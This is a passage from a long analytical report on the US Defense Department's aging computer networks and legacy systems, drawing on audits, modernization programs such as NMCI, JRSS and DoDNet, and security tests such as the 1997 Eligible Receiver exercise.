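The act was less suited to preventing neglect. Officials have to justify buying a new system, but not leaving an old switch in place another year. The act also didn't reserve any money for replacing equipment. A separate law requires the CIO to review the components' budgets each year, and according to Arrington, those reviews began only with the fiscal 2020 budget, when the act was more than twenty years old.

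### Did the money go to weapons?

Rounds's description of computing budgets as a "bill payer" fits how the budget process works, but he gave no sums. There seems to be no public figure for the backlog of overdue switches and cables on military bases, including the Air Force's. This makes it hard to identify a particular weapon that received money meant for a particular network.

In 1998, GAO recommended that Congress cut $181 million, or about 1.5 percent, from the Defense Department's computing request for fiscal 1999, according to Nextgov's *GAO suggests cuts in DOD '99 IT budget* (1998). GAO recommended the cut because schedules had slipped, requirements had changed and other funding problems had come up since the department wrote its budget. The recommendation didn't propose giving the money to weapons.

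But GAO wrote such letters every year, at the appropriators' request, to help them find savings before the House and Senate agreed on a final defense bill. Lawmakers could then use the savings elsewhere in the bill, so money cut from a late computing project might help pay for an aircraft without anyone having compared the two. The department lost $700 million on abandoned supply systems, nearly four times the proposed cut, so in the 1990s mismanagement could damage a computing budget as much as competition from weapons could.

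The Senate Appropriations Committee's recommendations for fiscal 2027 are better evidence that weapons have priority. The committee wanted to add about $92 billion for "critical areas", and its examples were mostly weapons, including munitions, drones, missile defense and ships. The list also included readiness but not computer networks, though the committee didn't present it as complete. The bill's total was almost exactly what the president had requested, so the committee had to offset these additions with cuts elsewhere. This doesn't show that it cut computing, but programs outside the favored areas were more exposed to cuts.

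The Department of War makes nearly the opposite complaint in its 2027 overview, arguing that for many years defense spending put maintaining aging equipment ahead of new weapons and research. It wants to reverse this by putting more than half of the 2027 budget into procurement and research. The department has a reason to describe past budgets this way, since it is asking for a record sum, but a similar complaint is decades old. GAO's *Future Years Defense Program* (1998) found that the department had failed to shift money from infrastructure to modernization, and that infrastructure took 59 percent of the budget in both 1994 and 1997.

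In that study, "infrastructure" meant all kinds of support, including bases, training and medical care. The department could spend heavily on these, and on keeping old aircraft flying, while still neglecting its network switches. If so, network upkeep would have lost money to other maintenance as well as to new weapons, and the Post's account would be too simple. The 2027 plan could add to the pressure if operating accounts have to pay for patches and repairs while most of the growth goes elsewhere. Procurement money can also buy new network equipment, so the effect depends on how the services divide that money.

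### What the budgets leave out

The computing totals exclude most of the computers inside weapons. In 1995 GAO cited a department estimate of $24 billion to $32 billion a year for software in weapons alone. Four years later Brock put the department's other computing at about $11 billion. Some money for "advanced weapons" therefore pays for computers, and part of it may replace old ones. A fighter's new processor would count as spending on the aircraft, although it needs patches like any other computer.

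The Pentagon's budget totals for cyberspace activities include classified programs, but the department has traditionally submitted the details in a classified annex, according to the Congressional Research Service. An outsider can therefore see that the budget went up, but not whether the increase paid for replacement equipment, new monitoring tools or attacks on foreign networks.

Some organizations also cover their costs by charging other parts of the department for services. For example, a network provider might charge an Army office for its connection and use part of the fee to replace routers. The Army's budget then shows a payment for service, but not whether the provider set aside enough for new equipment.

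Budgets record what the department plans to buy or has bought, not what it needed. A service with 10,000 switches might report buying 1,200 a year, and the figure would be the same whether it needed 1,200 or 2,000. To calculate the shortfall, an outsider would also need a list of the switches with each one's age, end-of-support date and replacement price.

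## What audits have found about old systems

GAO, which audits the Pentagon for Congress, and the department's own inspector general can ask for equipment lists that outsiders never see. But most of what they have published about old computers concerns business systems and one well-known system in the nuclear forces. They have published much less about the switches and routers that Stanton's complaint covers.

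In 2016 GAO asked 12 federal agencies for their three oldest systems. The Defense Department named the 1963 Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), a 1964 planning system called Compass, and a 1971 series of equipment labeled AN/WLR-9B(V). It left out MOCAS, a contractor payment system that most accounts date to 1958. The agencies reported the ages themselves, and some told GAO that they didn't track the ages of individual systems.

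| System | Purpose | Technology | Known risk | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACCS (1963) | Sends emergency messages to nuclear forces | 1970s IBM computer, with floppy disks until 2019 | Spare parts are obsolete and hard to find | In use in October 2019, with the Air Force seeking a replacement |
| Compass (1964) | Plans operations and the movement of forces | In 2016, a 2008 version of Windows and a 2009 database | Software close to the end of its support | Move to a newer database planned for the end of 2016 |
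| MOCAS (1958) | Administers and pays contracts | Mainframe with over 2 million lines of code | Few programmers know the language | In use in 2026 |

The ages on GAO's list can mean little. GAO listed Compass as 52 years old, but its programmers had used Java, a language first released in 1995, and its Windows server software was about eight years old. The 52 years seems to be how long the department has used some system for this job, rather than the age of any computer in it. Microsoft ended general support for that version of Windows in 2020, so the risk today depends on whether the department upgraded in time.

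### The nuclear system with floppy disks

SACCS carries emergency action messages to missile, bomber and tanker crews. When GAO profiled it, the system had 175 users and ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s. It stored data on eight-inch floppy disks that held 80 kilobytes each, less than a typical phone photo. Its programmers had used assembly language, which usually works only on the make of computer it was written for, so the Air Force couldn't simply copy the programs onto a newer machine.

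Pentagon spokeswoman Valerie Henderson said the department kept the system "because, in short, it still works," according to International Business Times. Cost doesn't explain the delay very well, since GAO put a full replacement at $60 million and the department spent about $23.5 billion running its existing unclassified systems in fiscal 2015.

The department told GAO that it would replace the floppy disks in SACCS by September 2017 and the whole system in fiscal 2020. Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* reported that the Air Force got rid of the disks in June 2019, nearly two years late. In October 2019 an officer confirmed that the Air Force was seeking a replacement for SACCS but would not discuss it.

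SACCS was old, but the Air Force maintained it carefully. Technicians repaired its circuit boards under microscopes, and some had done this for more than ten years. Young Air Force programmers constantly updated its software.

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron looked after SACCS, thought its age made it secure. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he told Insinna, referring to the number that identifies a device on the internet and similar networks. An attacker on the internet would have trouble reaching such a machine, but one who got into the programmers' workplace could try to tamper with new code before they loaded it. Rossi also said recent changes had improved "speed or connectivity", and more connections can give attackers more ways in.

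SACCS benefits from its isolation, which a modern replacement might lose. The Washington Times (2019) attributed the system's reputation for being unhackable to its age, since it predates the internet. Age can't be the reason, because MOCAS is older and exchanges data with dozens of other systems.

The public record is inconclusive on whether SACCS is still running. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), the general in charge of the Air Force's bombers and nuclear missiles, told senators that the nuclear command systems the president relies on "are built on Cold War-era architecture". The remark covers a whole family of systems, some of which may have modern parts. Davis also described several upgrades, including a digital network that doesn't depend on satellites.

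### The contract payment system

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) administers contracts with a system called Mechanization of Contract Administration Services (MOCAS), and the Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS) uses the same system to pay them. In fiscal 2018, MOCAS handled about 700,000 invoices and paid out $167.2 billion (DFAS, 2019), or about $460 million a day.

The system is written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. It is hard to find people who can change the code, though COBOL is not a security flaw in itself. Gartner, a research company that GAO cited, expected COBOL systems to become more expensive as the number of skilled programmers fell.

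The department has tried to replace or convert MOCAS for more than twenty years. In its history of the system, DCMA wrote that people had declared MOCAS "interim, moribund, and even dead and buried", and that it was last due to retire in 2002. In 2004, DFAS hired a company for almost $15 million to move it to a modern type of database, according to Nextgov's *Aeon to update DFAS system* (2004). Nextgov's *DoD plans upgrade to COBOL-based contract system* (2014) reported that DCMA was asking industry how to convert the mainframe system.

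In 2016 the department chose seven companies for a contract worth up to $142 million to modernize MOCAS, its contract management system. MOCAS then managed some 334,000 contracts worth about $1.2 trillion and had 50 connections to other financial and contracting systems, according to Defense One's *DOD names 7 to $142M deal for modernizing contract system* (2016). Any replacement must work with all of those connections, or the systems at the other end must be changed. An attacker who breaks into one of the connected systems might be able to send MOCAS false data.

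The department seems to have used little of that contract. HigherGov's *Mechanization of Contract Administration Services (MOCAS) Lifecycle Investment Management Support* lists about $7.6 million in commitments, or 5 percent of the maximum, although the department could place orders until December 2025. It may have paid for the work in other ways. DCMA's fiscal 2025 budget documents describe a wider program to modernize its "aging" contract administration systems.

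In April 2019 DFAS said it had "no retirement plans" for MOCAS and had updated its hardware two months earlier. In spring 2026 the agency was looking for a contractor to administer MOCAS and other finance systems, including installing patches. MOCAS is therefore a better example of postponed replacement than of skipped maintenance.

The DoD Inspector General has examined MOCAS more than once. Its *Audit Report on the General and Application Controls* (1997) looked at the system's controls, which include limits on who can use it. Its *Audit of the Accuracy of the Improper Payment Estimates* (2020) examined whether DFAS had correctly identified and reported payments it should not have made, so it provides little evidence about whether a hacker could get into the system.

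### Pay systems, unsupported software and incomplete lists

The Air Force and Navy have been building new systems for personnel and pay. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) listed both as not yet operational, so the two services were still using older systems to pay their people.

DFAS may not fully understand one of its older finance systems. In June 2026 it was seeking a company to analyze and reverse-engineer a COBOL system that runs on a Unisys mainframe, so that it could plan a modernization. Owners usually need to reverse-engineer a program, or work out what it does from its code, when the documentation is missing or out of date and the people who wrote the program have left.

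In their security reports for fiscal 2014, all 12 agencies that GAO studied in 2016 said they used unsupported operating systems and components. Five of them, including the Defense Department, still had Microsoft operating systems from the 1980s and 1990s that the company had stopped supporting more than a decade earlier. This is the audit finding closest to Stanton's later complaint that operators could no longer put off operating-system upgrades.

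GAO did not say how many machines it meant, so the finding could refer to a few computers attached to laboratory instruments or thousands on office desks. Some of the "unsupported" machines may have received paid fixes, as the Navy's Windows XP computers did. Paying for support reduces the danger from known flaws but lets an organization put off the upgrade for longer.

GAO's 2016 review also found that the department spent 77 percent of its computing money on running existing systems in fiscal 2015, up from 63 percent in fiscal 2010. The two figures aren't fully comparable because only the earlier one includes classified spending. The department partly agreed with GAO's recommendations, and GAO thought the department's plans were consistent with what the auditors wanted.

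In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's list of its financial systems was incomplete and that its plans for making those systems comply with the rules were inadequate, according to MeriTalk. The department could save up to $728 million by retiring old systems it had no plans to modernize. The inspector general was mainly concerned with reliable accounts. But auditors regularly examine financial systems, so the department's records of equipment that gets less scrutiny are unlikely to be better.

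### GAO's review of 24 programs

When the Post's article appeared in September 2026, Raw Story reported that GAO's 2025 assessment of 24 Pentagon computing programs had found two with no strategy "at all" for cybersecurity risk and four that had not planned for "stronger defenses". The numbers are right, but the wording overstates the first finding.

Congress requires GAO to review the department's computing programs every year until 2029. For the 2025 review, GAO sent a questionnaire to the offices that run 24 major business programs, compared their answers with the department's rules, and asked officials about missing documents. By March 2025, 22 of the programs had an approved cybersecurity strategy, a document that sets out a program's security requirements and prepares for testing them. Officials for one of the other two programs said they planned to have a strategy by December 2025,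 and officials for the other said they had no date for one.

A program without an approved cyber strategy may still have a draft. Defense One's *Several Pentagon IT programs still lack a cyber strategy, watchdog finds* (2024) reported that draft strategies were awaiting approval when GAO published the previous edition of its report. That edition did not name the programs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the gap affected a large payroll system or a small one.

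The "stronger defenses" were zero trust, which the department wants all its organizations to adopt to a set level by the end of fiscal 2027. Fourteen programs had started to some extent, six planned to, and four had no plans. GAO's summary listed 20 programs as "implementing" zero trust, although six of them had not started. Pentagon officials said one of the four programs without plans was relying on a larger organization's strategy.

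Ten programs lacked an approved strategy in GAO's 2022 report, six in each of the next two years, and two in 2025. The department agreed in 2022 to fix the problem, and it mostly has. But GAO did not evaluate what the strategies said, so these counts don't show whether the approved ones were thorough.

Most of the programs, 23 in all, had also done some kind of security assessment, and a majority had used penetration tests, in which independent testers try to get past a system's defenses. The test results would be better evidence of the danger than the number of programs that ran tests. In a June 2025 article about the review, GAO warned that the missing strategies and plans put business systems at risk of a breach. That is a reasonable inference from gaps in planning, but GAO did not try to break into the systems. Its 2018 report on the security of weapons, by contrast, drew on tests in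 which teams attacked them.

Fourteen of the 24 programs named budget constraints as a challenge in software development or cybersecurity, more than named any other problem. Nine named rapidly changing security requirements, and six named staff turnover. These answers give some support to the view that money was short, but most program offices would like a bigger budget, and GAO didn't ask whether their money had gone to weapons.

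The 24 programs are a small part of the department's computing. Together they were expected to cost $10.9 billion over three years, or about $3.6 billion a year, while the department requested $47.8 billion for unclassified computing in fiscal 2025. A business system normally counts as major if its budget is over $250 million across the department's five-year plan. MOCAS falls outside the review because it is a "non-major" investment, according to HigherGov's *Mechanization of Contract Administration Services*, even though it pays out far more than $250 million every day.

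The review is also not mainly about old systems. Five of the 24 programs had not yet gone into use, and 11 were still adding new functions. Some of the programs were meant to replace the systems that worry auditors most. A perfect score would have shown that the department was planning security for its largest business programs, but a base's network switches could still have been years past the end of support.

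### The most critical legacy systems

GAO also examined 65 old systems across the government in 2019 and chose the ten most critical to replace, including one at the Defense Department. The department had finished modernizing its system by July 2025, FedScoop reported, but seven of the ten agencies had not finished theirs.

GAO's new list in 2025 included 11 systems at ten agencies. One again belonged to the Defense Department and, at 60 years old, was the oldest, according to MeriTalk. If that age is accurate, the system dates from about 1965 and is probably neither SACCS nor MOCAS.

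Of the 11 federal legacy systems GAO identified as most in need of modernization, eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. MeriTalk reported that four had unsupported hardware or software. These totals cover systems at ten agencies, so they don't show which problems the Pentagon's system had. Only three of the agencies had modernization plans with everything GAO looks for.

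GAO chose these systems because they had problems, and most agencies had only one on the list. So the list can't show whether the Pentagon has more old systems than other departments, or what share of its systems is unsafe.

Audits of civilian agencies weaken the idea that weapons spending is the main reason the Pentagon neglected its networks. These agencies don't buy fighter jets, yet they have much the same problem. In 2016 the Treasury was keeping taxpayers' records in systems about 56 years old, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had a timekeeping system from 1963. In GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization* (2025), GAO's Kevin Walsh said of the whole government, "We've been kicking this can down the road." About 80 percent of federal computing money goes to existing systems. Weapons may still have taken money from the Pentagon's networks, but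 agencies seem to postpone modernization whatever else they have to buy.

### On the high-risk list since 1995

GAO has kept the department's effort to modernize its business systems on its high-risk list since 1995. The list is for government programs that are especially open to waste, fraud and mismanagement or that need major reform. The date almost matches the start of the three decades Stanton described, but GAO was mainly worried about how the department chose and managed its systems. The department had far too many systems and had wasted money on projects such as the supply systems it abandoned in the 1990s.

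Congress tried to fix this by requiring officials to approve each business system before the department develops it and to certify it again every year. Officials are supposed to check that the organization has simplified its procedures first, so that it doesn't pay for software to automate a bad process. They also check that the system fits the department's overall design for its business systems, that there are plans for what it must do and how to buy it, and that auditors will be able to rely on its records.

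In 2023 GAO compared these requirements with the instructions that the department, the military departments and the defense agencies gave their staff. It found that the instructions did not fully explain how to meet them, and that the department did not apply key ones to some systems. An official could therefore certify an old system for another year without good evidence that it was worth keeping.

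The department issued new certification guidance in October 2024, but the problem persisted. In a 2026 report on the Defense Travel System, which staff use to arrange official trips, GAO asked the department to show that the system met all legal requirements for approval and certification. In April 2026, the department sent GAO a plan for carrying out another of the report's recommendations, and more formal plans were due in July.

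The department has made more progress in closing old systems. The Navy acknowledged in 2020 that it had spent billions of dollars maintaining outdated finance systems, and it has since shut down at least 11 of them, according to ExecutiveGov. The department as a whole aims to retire or migrate every business system on schedule. It achieved 40 percent of that goal in fiscal 2023 and 67 percent in fiscal 2024, GAO reported in its 2025 assessment. Late systems still need patching until they close. The CIO's office promised to check the planned dates with each component before the year began and to track delays.

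## What became of the major modernization programs

The Pentagon has spent billions of dollars since 2000 trying to rebuild large parts of its networks, which is further evidence against reports that they went nearly 30 years without major upgrades. But several of the programs left the networks less secure than the department had planned, and old systems often stayed in use alongside the new ones.

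### The Navy Marine Corps Intranet

In October 2000 the Navy hired Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a computer services company, to replace thousands of separate networks with one, the Navy Marine Corps Intranet (NMCI). The Navy paid EDS a fixed price for each "seat", roughly one user's computer with its software and network service, instead of buying the equipment itself. The first contract covered an estimated 412,000 to 416,000 seats for at least $4.1 billion over five years, according to Defense Industry Daily. It later grew to $9.3 billion over ten years.

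Paying by the seat should make upkeep harder to postpone, because the contractor owes the Navy a working service whether or not a base commander can find money for new switches. But the Navy still had to check that it was getting what it paid for. In 2000 it wrote a plan for measuring whether NMCI achieved its goals, but did not carry it out because officials prioritized installing seats. GAO found that after six years and $3.7 billion, NMCI had met 3 of 20 performance targets. The Navy called the program a strategic success, but its officials could not give GAO data to support that claim.

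Network operators were the least satisfied with NMCI, giving it an average of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (dissatisfied) to 3. Commanders gave it an average of 0.8. The Navy counted 74 percent of ordinary users as satisfied in early 2006, but that included anyone whose score was at least 5.5 out of 10.

Old applications were part of the problem. The Navy had planned to bring NMCI to its shipyards and aircraft repair depots in fiscal 2002, but GAO reported that year that the rollout there would be delayed until late fiscal 2003. Staff at five of these sites later told GAO that they still relied on their existing systems for daily work because NMCI did not meet their needs. At that point the Navy was paying for the new network while the old systems still needed patches.

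The Navy next planned to replace NMCI with the Next Generation Enterprise Network, at a cost of about $50 billion through fiscal 2025, according to GAO. Inside Defense's *NGEN Alternatives* reported GAO's finding that the Navy's cost estimates were unreliable and that it had chosen an approach it had not analyzed. The planned spending shows that the Navy was not ignoring its network, though it could still spend the money badly.

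### The Joint Information Environment

In August 2010 the defense secretary announced a plan to consolidate the whole department's computing, which became the Joint Information Environment (JIE). Its most urgent part was the Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS). A security stack is a group of routers, firewalls and other devices that inspects the traffic entering and leaving a base. The department wanted to replace its roughly 1,000 stacks, which differed from base to base, with 48 standard ones at 25 locations, according to GAO's *Joint Information Environment* (2016). This would leave fewer entrances for attackers to try and for defenders to watch.

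By March 2019, JRSS had reduced the number of NIPRNet access points by a net 131. DISA had 13 stacks working on the network, and 144 bases and other installations sent their traffic through them. But the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation of the Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2019) found that the program was not fully achieving its other aims, which included giving defenders timely information about attacks. By then the department had set aside about $1.3 billion for JRSS and expected to spend another $900 million by fiscal 2023.

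The auditors traced much of the failure to officials' decision to class JRSS as a technology refresh, a routine replacement of the stacks that the services already had. Department rules required any new computing program expected to cost more than $520 million to have approved requirements, a test plan and a training plan. JRSS was expected to cost about four times that much, but the rules did not apply to it because it was classed as a refresh.

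DISA therefore started installing the stacks almost two years before the CIO's office issued a document describing what the stacks had to do. That document left out tasks operators needed to perform, such as reviewing log files for signs of an intruder. U.S. Cyber Command issued its training requirements nearly three years after the first organizations moved to JRSS. In the year to April 2018, DISA gave realistic practice sessions to only 3 of 37 Army operators and 10 of 186 Air Force operators. DISA officials said they lacked money for instructors, classrooms and equipment.

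DISA also failed to repair serious vulnerabilities on the stacks as its own plan required. The public version of the audit omits the details, so outsiders can't tell how long the flaws stayed open. But the department was already putting off maintenance on new security equipment, so buying it had not ended the habit that Stanton complained about.

### Why JRSS went ahead despite bad tests

The Pentagon's independent tester, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had warned about JRSS well before the audit. Its fiscal 2016 review, *Joint Information Environment (JIE)*, described a test in which key JRSS security functions did not work well enough to use. Testers found more than three dozen deficiencies. The Air Force still planned to put 14 more bases behind the stacks by the end of that year.

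The Air Force then postponed another test because it already knew about problems with the technology, training and procedures. According to DOT&E, the commander of the 24th Air Force worried that the testers might publish an unfavorable report on JRSS. The services therefore decided to install the equipment without the evidence they most needed, on whether trained defenders could use it to catch an attacker.

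Staff shortages made this worse. According to DOT&E, Air Force operators told testers in fiscal 2017 that a DISA operations center was managing nine stacks with enough staff for four, and that the Air Force had filled only half of its own JRSS jobs. An understaffed stack may block known attacks automatically, but its operators don't have time to investigate unfamiliar ones.

No single manager had the power to stop JIE and fix it. It was not a "program of record", which has its own place in the long-term budget plan and normally a manager responsible for its cost and schedule. The CIO led JIE by committee, DISA installed the equipment, and the services shared the cost and managed their own use of it. The program's scope also changed. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Massive IT Consolidation Plan Is In Trouble* (2016), a 2013 strategy included cutting the number of software applications,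 but officials left this out and added other projects when they briefed congressional staff two years later.

Terry Halvorsen, the Pentagon's CIO in 2016, told FedScoop that GAO had criticized JIE without fully understanding its purpose. Officials saw JIE as a way of managing continual improvement, without a fixed beginning or end. That is reasonable for a network, which always needs more work, but they should still have defined the cost and purpose of JRSS, because it was a specific set of equipment for specific places.

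In February 2020 testers examined the version of JRSS for the SIPRNet, the secret network. According to DOT&E, the poor results helped persuade the program office to shut down the stacks it had installed there. DOT&E's *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)* reports that in July 2021 the CIO dropped the SIPRNet version and decided to retire JRSS on the NIPRNet within five years. The department later set the retirement date at the end of fiscal 2027, more than a year past that limit. Until then, some bases will depend on equipment that testers repeatedly found did not help defenders stop realistic attacks.

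### Windows 10

The department-wide move to Windows 10 had a clearer aim, which was to put every component on a single, more secure operating system. In February 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter ordered the components to make the change by January 2017. They missed the deadline, and the work continued into 2018. The components paid for the move from their own budgets.

Installing Windows takes about an hour, but a computer can't switch to a new version until every program its user needs works on it. If a program doesn't, someone has to rewrite it, replace it or get permission to keep the computer on the old version. The Pentagon has to repeat this work when Microsoft ends general support for a version, as it did for Windows 10 in October 2025, less than ten years after Carter's order.

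### DoDNet and Thunderdome

DISA's effort to put the defense agencies on a single network, DoDNet, has gone better than JRSS but has far to go. In 2022, DISA hired the contractor Leidos for up to ten years to move 22 agencies and nearly 400,000 users, at a cost of up to $11.5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Potential $11.5 Billion Defense Enclave Services Contract To Leidos*. *DISA is transforming connectivity* (Buechel and Walden, 2023) reported that the following year DISA moved more than 10,000 of its own users in six weeks and shut down their old network. The shutdown matters because an old network left running still needs patches and gives attackers a way in.

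DISA had moved over 40,000 users to DoDNet by March 2026, about a tenth of the number originally planned. In February, Leidos said it expected to move more than 100,000 others over the next 18 months, according to Intelligence Community News' *Leidos to launch next phase of DODNet transformation*. If it succeeds, by August 2027 DoDNet will have a little over a third of the users originally planned. The agencies waiting to move include the Defense Manpower Data Center, whose data breach led two Marines to sue the Pentagon.

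Nearly 950 early users rated their move to the new network 4.1 out of 5 on average, according to Walden (2022), in *DISA 4th Estate Network Optimization Program scores high with migrated customers*. DISA ran the survey itself and asked about matters such as instructions and technical support, so the score doesn't show whether the new network is safer.

DoDNet's security depends on Thunderdome, DISA's zero-trust successor to JRSS. The regional stacks inspected traffic at the entrance to a base, while Thunderdome also checks users and devices already inside. DISA paid the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton $6.8 million to develop a prototype in 2022, ordered the full version in 2023, and put it on the NIPRNet for itself and other defense agencies in fiscal 2024.

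Stanton told senators in March 2026 that Thunderdome was "proven", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. GovCIO Media's *DISA, Navy Progress in Zero Trust Implementation Goals* reported that it had passed 152 zero trust exercises. Those exercises are good evidence that it has the functions the department wants. They don't show whether busy defenders can use it against a skilled attacker, which is where JRSS failed. Testers did an early security assessment of Thunderdome but ran no operationally realistic test of it in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)-Related Enterprise Information Technology Initiatives*. DISA planned to pay for such tests the next year.

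Independent testers may also have less chance to find problems with Thunderdome than they had with JRSS. Thunderdome uses the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying new systems. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on that route in February 2026, after a reorganization cut its staff. However, Stanton said in his written statement that DISA was investing heavily in training people to configure and run Thunderdome, something the department had neglected with JRSS.

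### The secret network

The SIPRNet has had several upgrades, but officials still consider it out of date. DISA completed one modernization project in 2018 (Edwards, *DISA Completes SIPRNet Classified Network Modernization Project*). Four years later, the agency described the network's framework as "antiquated" and, citing lessons from the war in Ukraine, extended the Thunderdome prototype to cover it (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*). The CIO had also decided to drop JRSS on the SIPRNet, which left the network without the upgrade the department had planned for it.

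The Thunderdome design that DISA was using on the NIPRNet relies partly on commercial cloud services. Some of these had no equivalent on the secret SIPRNet, a DISA official explained in GovCIO Media's *DISA Extends Thunderdome Zero Trust Prototype for Classified Network*, so the agency needed equipment on its own premises instead. DISA planned to install Thunderdome on the SIPRNet in fiscal 2025, but Stanton's March 2026 statement included no figures for its use on that network.

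Stanton described a larger plan to merge many single-purpose secret networks into one. Commanders who need a network for a new mission often build it from scratch, which can take months. DISA wants them to assemble it from standard parts instead. The combatant commands' move to a network called CommandNet is at an earlier stage. DISA was still gathering data in June 2026, and planned to survey the commands' networks in fiscal 2027 and start moving users in fiscal 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *DISA to begin migrating combatant commands to unified IT network in 2028* (2026). Rob Johnson, an engineer on DoDNet, said the job would be hard because each command has its own design and priorities. A shared network will probably require each command to accept features that only the others need.

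### A small move that finished

In September 2026 the Navy announced that it had moved promotion and personnel records from its data center in Millington, Tennessee, to the cloud. The records had depended on one aging building, which needed regular spending on hardware, cooling and specialist staff. A fire or flood there could have interrupted the Navy's personnel work. The move took "months" and kept sailors' data safe, according to the Navy's *Navy Completes Millington Data Center Migration, Strengthening Digital Foundation of MyNavy HR* (2026). The Navy did not give the cost or publish any independent test.

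The Navy had advantages that JRSS lacked. It owned the records and the building, and the personnel offices did not have to persuade another service to change its network. The move was also limited in scope. Moving programs to new hardware in a cloud company's data center does not by itself modernize them, and the Navy described the move as the first step in replacing its older personnel systems.

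### Authority to operate

Each of these programs needed an approval called an authority to operate before its equipment could carry traffic. The approval is part of a wider procedure called the risk management framework. A system's owners first judge how much harm a break-in could do, then install security measures to match, such as encryption or limits on who can log in. After the measures are tested, an official weighs the remaining risks and can approve the system, attach conditions or refuse.

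An approval often lasts as long as three years. During that time, the owners are supposed to watch for new problems and report major changes.

Davies, the CIO, told the Senate hearing in March 2026 that the framework was "broken", "fragmented" and "static". "Static" referred to the snapshot that assessors take on the day of the test. As an example of fragmentation, she said people found it very difficult to reuse another organization's work. If the Air Force has already tested a program, the Army should be able to "inherit" the results and check only what is different about its own network. Because this is so difficult, people are likely to repeat the same tests while the older program stays in use.

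She wants shared, regularly updated records of test results, automatic scanning of code as programmers write it, and continual checks after a system goes into use. The department's new chief information security officer was to run the reform. Senator Rounds had opened the hearing by saying that companies can write and release software in minutes, hours or days, while the department's procedures for buying and approving it take far longer.

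Senator Rosen supported a faster process but warned Davies about changing systems quickly "without the proper audits and controls", and Davies agreed. Inherited approval also carries this risk, because the Army may install a program without looking for a flaw that the Air Force's testers missed.

JRSS gives some support to both of them. The department installed the stacks too fast, without settled requirements or good test results, which is the danger Rosen described. But DISA also left serious vulnerabilities open after installation, which continual checks might have made harder to overlook. Removing duplicate paperwork would help, but a reform that also removed realistic testing would make it easier to repeat the mistakes of JRSS.

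### How much of the delay came from lack of money

| Program | Cost | Result | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMCI | $9.3 billion contract | A shared Navy network that met 3 of 20 targets by 2006 | Poor measurement; old applications |
| JRSS | About $2.2 billion planned through fiscal 2023 | Fewer entrances, but little help against realistic attacks | Divided control; late requirements; too little training and testing |
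| Windows 10 | Spread across the components' budgets | Finished late | Old applications and equipment |
| DoDNet | Up to $11.5 billion | Over 40,000 of nearly 400,000 users by March 2026 | Many separate networks to merge |
| SIPRNet upgrades | $6.8 million for the initial Thunderdome prototype | One project finished in 2018; further work under way | Failed JRSS version; fewer cloud services |
| Millington | The Navy gave no figure | Finished in 2026 | Limited to personnel records |

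GAO, the inspector general and DOT&E did not divide the delays by cause, so nobody can calculate how much of the delay was due to money. They also tend to examine programs that are large or in trouble, while most of the favorable reports about DoDNet come from DISA and its contractor. Still, the programs that struggled most had billions of dollars. With more money, the services could have installed JRSS sooner, but DOT&E was urging them to stop installing it until tests showed that operators could use it.

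Money did run short for the training and testing that make equipment useful. DISA blamed its limited JRSS training on a lack of funds, and it did not pay for operational testing of the department's new identity-checking system in fiscal 2024. In an earlier review of JIE, DOT&E attributed a delayed test in Europe to the services' funding priorities, the difficulty of connecting the equipment, and poor control of the schedule. Training and testing cost much less than the hardware, and officials can cut them without canceling a program.

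Divided control probably hurt JRSS more than the size of its budget did. The services could choose when to join, how many people to assign and whether to go ahead with a test. DISA had far more freedom when it moved its own staff to DoDNet. But its staff were a smaller and simpler group than the users of JRSS, so their quick move doesn't prove that central control would work everywhere. NMCI disappointed the people who ran it even though it had one customer and one main contractor.

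The military services can still build their own zero-trust systems instead of adopting Thunderdome, according to DOT&E. Separate designs would preserve some of the variety that Stanton wants to eliminate.

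## What security tests and break-ins show

Security testers could break into military networks easily in 1997, when most of the three decades of postponed upkeep that Stanton describes were still to come. In the real break-ins since then whose causes are public, intruders mostly used unsafe settings, missing passwords or fixable flaws. Officials have not publicly blamed any of the break-ins described below on equipment that was past its end of support.

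### The exercise of 1997

In June 1997 the Joint Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver to find out whether hackers could disrupt the military's computers. The people running the target networks had no warning. A team of about 25 from the National Security Agency (NSA) played the attackers, using only ordinary computers and hacking software that anyone could download. The planners had allowed two weeks, with the option of two more, but the team finished in four days, according to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016). The team hacked into the command center that would pass on the president's orders in a war.

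Some users had chosen "password" as their password. One member of the team got a password by phoning the Joint Staff's intelligence office and pretending to be from the Pentagon's computer department. The team only simulated its attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines, so the exercise couldn't show whether those attacks would have worked.

Eligible Receiver shows that the networks were insecure at the start of the period Stanton described. It does not show that old equipment was the reason, because new computers would not have stopped the phone call. The exercise persuaded officials that nobody was in charge of defending the networks as a whole. In 1998 the department set up a small task force to do that, a distant predecessor of Cyber Defense Command.

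### Tests of new weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) covered much newer technology. The auditors reviewed the results of tests that the department had run between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development, and interviewed testers and program officials. The testers had found that nearly all of these weapons had vulnerabilities that could endanger their missions.

Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default passwords, which testers could look up on the internet.

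The weapons had not yet entered service, so age can't explain these results. They were insecure too, although the Post's account contrasts well-funded advanced weapons with neglected networks. GAO thought the weapons were insecure mainly because the department had only recently begun to prioritize weapons security.

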